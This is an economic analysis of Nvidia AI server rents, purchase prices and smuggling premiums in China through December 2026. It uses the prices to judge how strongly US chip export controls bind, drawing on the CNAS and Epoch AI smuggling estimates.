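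But some of the fall may have started earlier. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that by 9 November, Nvidia was requiring its overseas cloud partners to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. That would have pushed out some Chinese renters a week before the rule. The article's headline put the black-market price of a B300 "rack", apparently an eight-GPU server, at $2.8 million, so most of the year's rise in purchase prices also seems to have come before the rule.

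Elon Musk offered another explanation for the fall in average contract rents, saying that rents were falling only for clusters below roughly 5,000 GPUs and still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections. Musk is an interested party, since SpaceX both rents out computing power and was looking for GB300s to rent. The dip was small compared with the rise before it, and the Liquid Compute index was still 58% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia gave investors a similar figure in November, saying that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch, according to 张 (2026), in *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*.

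### The break-even rent

The break-even rent links the two kinds of price. It is the hourly charge at which a server earns back what its owner paid for it:

Break-even rent = purchase price ÷ (GPUs × hours per year × years of use × share of hours rented)

For a $3 million B300 server that customers rent around the clock for four years, this is

$3,000,000 ÷ (8 × 8,760 × 4 × 1) ≈ $10.70 per GPU-hour

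before power and staff. If customers rent it for only 60% of the hours, the break-even rent rises to $17.84. Four years may also be generous. In July 2026, SMM used a three-year payback period to estimate what a buyer could pay for servers with RTX 5090 cards, and three years would put the B300's break-even rent at $14.27.

The following table compares break-even rents with market rents, again assuming four years of full use.

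| Server | Purchase price | Break-even rent | Market rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 in China, December 2026 | $3 million | $10.70 | $7.19 outside China |
| B300 in the US, November 2026 | $600,000 | $2.14 | $7.19 |
| H200 in China, October 2026 | 6 million yuan | $3.16 | $3.54 (August) |
| H100 in China, September 2024 | 2.5 million yuan | $1.23 | $1.77 (March 2025) |
| A100 in China, June 2026 | 600,000 yuan | $0.32 | $0.75 (September 2024) |

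An American who pays $600,000 for a B300 server and rents it out at $7.19 per GPU-hour recovers the price in about 14 months. A Chinese buyer who pays $3 million would need about six years at the same rent. Reported B300 rents vary widely, though. EconoTimes gave a figure of $10.85 for late November, at which the Chinese buyer would recover the price in about four years.

At October's rate of $7.72 per GPU-hour, renting eight B300s abroad for four years would have cost about $2.2 million. A Chinese company with unrestricted access to foreign data centers therefore had little reason to pay $2.8 million for a smuggled server, unless it needed the hardware in China or expected foreign rents to keep rising. Once the rule cuts off that access, the price of renting abroad will no longer limit what companies pay in China. Chinese B300 rents should then rise toward the break-even rent, or purchase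 prices should fall.

### Why rents can be low when purchase prices are high

Part of the contrast between cheap rents and high purchase prices comes from comparing different chips. The reports of cheap rents are mostly about the A100 and H100, while the highest purchase prices are for the B300. For the H200, whose rental and purchase prices date from within a few months of each other, the rent is close to break-even. Even at its tripled 2026 purchase price, the A100 needs to rent for only $0.32 per GPU-hour to break even over four years, or $0.63 if the old servers last just two. The small clouds were charging more than that in 2024, when rents were reportedly cheap.

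Overbuilding is the best explanation for the fall in H100 rents. An owner who bought a server for 3.2 million yuan and rented it out at the peak rate of 180,000 yuan a month could recover the price in 18 months, which would have attracted plenty of investors. Too many of them built data centers and had to compete for tenants. Since the money for the servers was already spent, it made sense to accept any rent that covered power and staff. An H100 server bought for 2.5 million yuan and rented for 60% of the hours would have needed $2.05 per GPU-hour to break even, but the market rate in March 2025 was $1.77.

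Sunk costs are a weaker explanation in 2026. An owner who keeps a server gives up its resale price, whatever the server originally cost. If resale prices stay high, owners should sell or ask for more rent.

Chips bought before the bans can explain some of the low A100 rents, but not the 58% fall in H100 rents. TrendForce notes that the United States never approved the H100 for sale in China, so the H100 servers in Chinese data centers were mostly diverted from elsewhere.

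Service quality accounts for some of the price difference between large and small clouds. Alibaba and ByteDance stressed stability and security, and Amazon also charged more than small American providers. Service quality explains less well why small Chinese providers were cheaper than small American ones, unless the Chinese service was worse. SMM's index does cover a basic product, a whole server rented for at least one month with electricity and limited bandwidth but no operations or maintenance (SMM 2026). Longer commitments usually bring lower rates, but the one-year lease in Zhejiang was still 18% cheaper than the one-year contracts that SemiAnalysis recorded in March.

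Published rents may also miss the worst of the shortage, because a few separate servers can't replace a large cluster. In July 2026, two buyers each wanted 128 H100 servers, and a service provider told SMM that no single supplier could deliver that many in one cluster. SMM doubted that the buyers needed them all. By the end of the month, operators were taking over scattered GPUs from small data centers and subletting them, according to SMM's *NVIDIA GPU 부족으로 전대 물결 촉발, 분산 자원 통합이 주류로 부상* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports that Zheng Zheng of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication told a conference in November that surplus and shortage existed at the same time. Training a model takes a large cluster, while running one often takes only a few servers. Some of the cheapest capacity is also in regions with few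 customers. A Chinese developer could therefore rent a single H100 server for less than an American would pay and still be unable to rent a thousand connected GPUs.

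## What the prices say about how strongly the controls bind

When restricted chips are plentiful in China, competition among sellers pushes the premium down to roughly the cost and risk of getting them past the controls. When chips are scarce, sellers can add a scarcity profit by charging as much as the most eager buyers will pay. A small premium therefore suggests that evasion is easy, and a large one suggests that supply is limited.

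The premium alone does not reveal whether China is getting more chips than before or fewer. In an invented example, a server costs $500,000 in the United States, and the monthly demand and supply in China depend on the Chinese price P, in thousands of dollars:

Demand = 1,600 − P

Supply = 400 + P

Suppose supply and demand are equal at a price of $600,000 per server, a premium of 20%, and buyers get 1,000 servers a month. The price could then rise to $1 million because a crackdown cuts monthly supply by 800 servers at every price, because an AI boom raises demand by 800, or because supply falls by 400 and demand rises by 400.

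| Case | Price in China | Premium | Servers sold | Demand at the US price | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $600,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Supply falls by 800 | $1,000,000 | 100% | 600 | 1,100 | 500 |
| Demand rises by 800 | $1,000,000 | 100% | 1,400 | 1,900 | 500 |
| Supply falls and demand rises by 400 each | $1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 |

The premium is the same in the last three cases, but sales fall by 40%, rise by 40% or stay the same. The shortfall, meaning the number of additional servers buyers would have bought at the US price, is 500 each time. Analysts who know how strongly buyers respond to price can therefore use the premium to estimate how much a barrier holds back, but they need a separate estimate of quantity to find out how much gets through.

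Small premiums can also mislead, because if fear of punishment keeps buyers away, demand falls and the premium shrinks even though the control is working. This happens to some extent in China, where industry sources told Pan and colleagues that many technology companies avoided holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books because they feared US sanctions.

### The CNAS argument of June 2025

The best-known use of prices to judge the controls is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Based on press reports, they concluded that smuggled chips were "not substantially more expensive" than legal ones in the United States and that lead times in 2024 were weeks, not months. Chinese buyers could apparently get banned chips quickly and for little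 more than Americans paid.

The paper gives its premium only in an endnote, which puts the median price in press reports 30% above the manufacturer's suggested price. This is close to the 28% to 37% premium on the large orders of 2024, as expected, since both figures rely on some of the same articles.

Prices were a small part of the case. Grunewald and Fist also cited China's long record of smuggling US technology, the performance gap between American and Chinese chips, reports of large shipments, and online listings. They searched two shopping sites, JD.com and Taobao, and the forum Baidu Tieba for H100 and H200 products and found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for card listings. The paper puts the total implied stock at around 100,000 H100s, which is about what those averages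 give if they apply to every listing:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

That is a big assumption, because only some of the Tieba sellers stated their stock. The paper calls the data patchy and warns that some listings were probably fake.

Its main estimate of quantity comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws uncertain inputs at random. For the more likely of two smuggling routes, the simulation multiplies 38 to 150 vendors by average monthly sales of 17 to 1,000 chips each. For the other, it assumes that cloud companies acting as fronts order 10,000 to 100,000 chips each and divert 40% to 99% of them. The median result was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The simulation does not use price as an input, so it can provide the separate quantity estimate needed to interpret the price evidence. But the two are not fully independent, because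 the vendor counts and order sizes come largely from the same newspaper investigations as the prices.

Grunewald and Fist also used the premium to compare smugglers' resources with those of BIS. At a 30% premium, smuggling 100,000 chips a year would bring a gross profit of $900 million, or $9,000 per chip. That is more than 16 times the $55 million BIS had for export enforcement in 2024, when a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Epoch AI's suggested premium of 50% to 100% would raise the profit to between $1.5 billion and $3 billion at the same implied list price of $30,000. These figures overstate what smugglers can spend on evasion, because they also have to pay for front companies, storage, transport and middlemen. But the gap is so wide that smugglers would still have more money than BIS even if the estimate were far too high.

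The paper concluded that the controls were "not currently working as intended" but "still significantly constrain Chinese companies". Both can be true because many chips can get past the controls while China still ends up with fewer than it would have bought in an open market.

### Epoch AI's two estimates

In April 2026, Epoch AI used evidence from both ends of the trade to estimate the total computing capacity smuggled into China. It measured the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity.

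Epoch AI started its diversion estimate with evidence from outside China, collecting indictments and press reports of diverted or missing chips. These add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI then lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators and reporters have found only a quarter of the diverted chips. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

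The resale estimate starts with vendors inside China and borrows much of the CNAS method, including its vendor count for 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, then scaled up the result to account for users who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total computing capacity, and the top of the interval would be most of it.

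This model uses prices only when a source reports sales in dollars instead of chips. For example, Epoch AI converts the $1 billion of sales that the *Financial Times* reported for mid-2025 into about 24,000 chips, or roughly $42,000 each. If buyers paid $55,000 per chip, they would have gotten only about 18,000 chips for the same amount.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024, 169,000 chips, is fairly close to the CNAS figure. This agreement only weakly supports either number because the two estimates share much of their method. The larger uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected, which price data cannot resolve.

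### Cheap evasion in 2025, scarcity in 2026

The quantity estimates strengthen the CNAS reading of 2024 and 2025. By Epoch AI's medians, smuggling grew from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers moved to more powerful chips. The premium on new servers did not rise steadily with it, going from about 30% on the 2024 orders to 50% on the B200 in July 2025 and about 17% on the B300 late that year. This suggests that supply is elastic, meaning that a slightly better price brings in many more chips. The estimates for the two years have wide, overlapping intervals, but the traders' accounts are consistent with them. In the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a distributor said "There's no shortage" and compared the trade to a seafood market.

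China's own rules probably had little effect on the mid-2025 premium. DIGITIMES reported that Chinese regulations let buyers import US-restricted chips if they cleared customs and paid tax, so the 50% premium mostly reflects the cost of evading US controls. It came to roughly $150,000 per server, which was substantial but affordable for a well-funded company.

By December 2026, both signs that CNAS had relied on had reversed. A B300 server cost at least 150% more in China than in the United States, and resellers in Shenzhen told reporters that it was out of stock. The 2025 paper's reasoning implies that the barriers to buying Nvidia chips had become much more effective. The paper also argued that better enforcement could curtail smuggling, and the sharpest price rises followed the Supermicro charges of March 2026.

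An increase this large is hard to explain without a serious disruption of supply. Measured against the highest published US price, the premium was about $1.8 million per server, roughly 12 times what it was in July 2025. Demand grew quickly, but if smugglers had been able to respond as they did in 2025, they would have brought in more servers and kept the premium down.

*倒卖B300*, an October 2026 investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reports that quotes for a B300 server in Shenzhen rose from 5.5–7 million yuan in April to over 15 million in September and over 17 million by 10 October. The magazine followed a middleman who spent two months looking for servers without completing a deal. One night he joined 40 or 50 people at a hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked was another middleman. On another occasion, a seller would sell one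 server only if the buyer also signed a contract for eight more to be delivered later.

These conditions are signs of real scarcity, but they also make the quotes less reliable, because several middlemen can advertise the same server. The middleman's fee was to be about 33,500 yuan, or 0.2% of the October price. Even many fees of this size would explain little of the premium. Most of it must go to people closer to the source, as profit or payment for risk.

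Erich Grunewald, co-author of the CNAS paper, forecast in 2026 that smuggling would supply about 10% of China's new computing capacity. Epoch AI attributes a much larger share of the total stock through 2025, one third, to smuggling, though the two figures cover different periods and may count China's other sources differently. Grunewald also considers supply elastic for those who pay. The 2026 prices suggest that this is true only at a much higher price than before, or only for buyers with better sources than the public market.

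High prices could eventually restore some of the supply. If a $600,000 server sells for $3 million, the gross profit on 23 servers equals BIS's entire 2024 enforcement budget. Grunewald and Fist calculated that it took about 800 servers at the 2024 premium. The larger profit per shipment gives smugglers far more reason to look for new routes and makes them harder for BIS to deter. If the premium stays high through 2027 despite this incentive, that will be better evidence that the controls bind than the peak price is.

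### Other explanations for the premium

China's import limits are the most serious complication. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong in early November equal about 600,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's measure, nearly as much as the median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. If Beijing let those chips in, the H200 premium would probably collapse, and the B300 premium would fall too because many buyers could use the H200 instead. Some of the B300 premium that appears to come from US controls therefore comes from China's limits on H200 imports. Comparing the two chips' prices does not separate the effects of US controls from those of Chinese import limits, because a block on either chip raises the price of both.

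Growing Chinese demand helps to explain why the premium rose in 2026 and not earlier, but there would have been little premium without a barrier between Chinese buyers and the world's supply. In an open world market, a surge in Chinese demand would have raised prices everywhere by a similar amount. Instead, it raised them mainly in China. The US price of a B300 rose by only about 10% between late 2025 and April, even though American demand for AI servers also grew in early 2026.

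The US baseline price affects the size of the premium but not the conclusion that one exists. If the B300s that came up for sale outside China after the remote-access rule lower the US server price from $600,000 to $540,000, the premium on a server that sells for $3 million in China rises from 400% to 456%, even though the Chinese price stays the same.

Overseas rental matters more for explaining the low premiums of 2025, when it reduced the number of buyers bidding for smuggled chips. Premiums may therefore have been low partly because renting was easy rather than because smuggling was. Epoch AI's total leaves out this rented capacity, so it understates how much Nvidia computing power Chinese companies were using. By early November 2026, Downing wrote, both renting abroad and buying cards that complied with the export rules were becoming difficult. Losing these alternatives would raise the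 price of smuggled servers even if smuggling had become no harder.

Domestic chips could lower the premium even if they were worse than Nvidia's and the controls stayed as strict as before. 方, relaying a Reuters report, writes that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, which would reduce their demand for Nvidia servers. President Trump has also said that the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China within two to three years, once newer hardware is out. A B300 server bought for $3 million could lose most of its resale value on the day of that approval, which should make buyers less willing to pay so much now.

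### The premium and the cost of a data center

A premium on servers raises the total cost of computing by a smaller percentage, because a data center also needs a building, power, cooling and staff. As an assumption, let servers make up 60% of a data center's lifetime cost at US prices, and let everything else cost the same in both countries. Then:

Increase in total cost = 0.6 × premium

| Server premium | Increase in total cost | Computing power for the same budget |
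|---|---|---|
| 30% (CNAS, 2024) | 18% | 85% |
| 50% (B200, July 2025) | 30% | 77% |
| 86% (B300, April 2026) | 52% | 66% |
| 150% (B300, December 2026, highest baseline) | 90% | 53% |
| 500% (B300, December 2026, lowest baseline) | 300% | 25% |

A Chinese company with a fixed budget would have lost 15% to 23% of its computing power at the premiums of 2024 and 2025. It would lose about half to three quarters at the premiums of December 2026. If servers were only 40% of the cost, the December loss would be 38% to 67%.

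Few companies would build a whole data center at the gray-market price, though. If a tenth of China's new computing capacity carried the December premium and the rest cost the same as in the United States, the total bill would rise by only 9% to 30%. This estimate doesn't account for the effects of using worse hardware. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist rated the best banned chip as two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one for AI training, and about seven times as powerful as the best chip Nvidia could legally export to China.

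### The dispute over whether the controls work

The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek is weak evidence about the stricter controls in place since October 2023, although many commentators who consider hardware controls futile took it as proof. Grunewald and Fist reply that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, on H800s, which Chinese companies could legally buy until October 2023 and which were only 10% to 30% less powerful than the unrestricted versions. The prices of 2024 and 2025 were better evidence that the controls were futile, because they suggested that a company with money could get what it wanted. That argument is hard to maintain at December 2026 prices, unless Beijing's restrictions account for almost all of the premium.

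Others think the controls leak but still raise costs and slow China down. DeepSeek's founder seemed to agree in 2024, when he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His complaint also points to a shortage that recorded prices can miss, because a company that cannot find a large, reliable supply at any price buys nothing. The price record is good evidence that the controls raise costs, especially for 2026. Whether Chinese AI progress slows as a result depends on how companies adapt, and the move to domestic chips could reduce the effect over time.

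After B300s turned up in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view, because evidence of large-scale smuggling could lead to stricter export rules. The statement is defensible globally, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips amounts to about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the same chips would make up about a third of China's.
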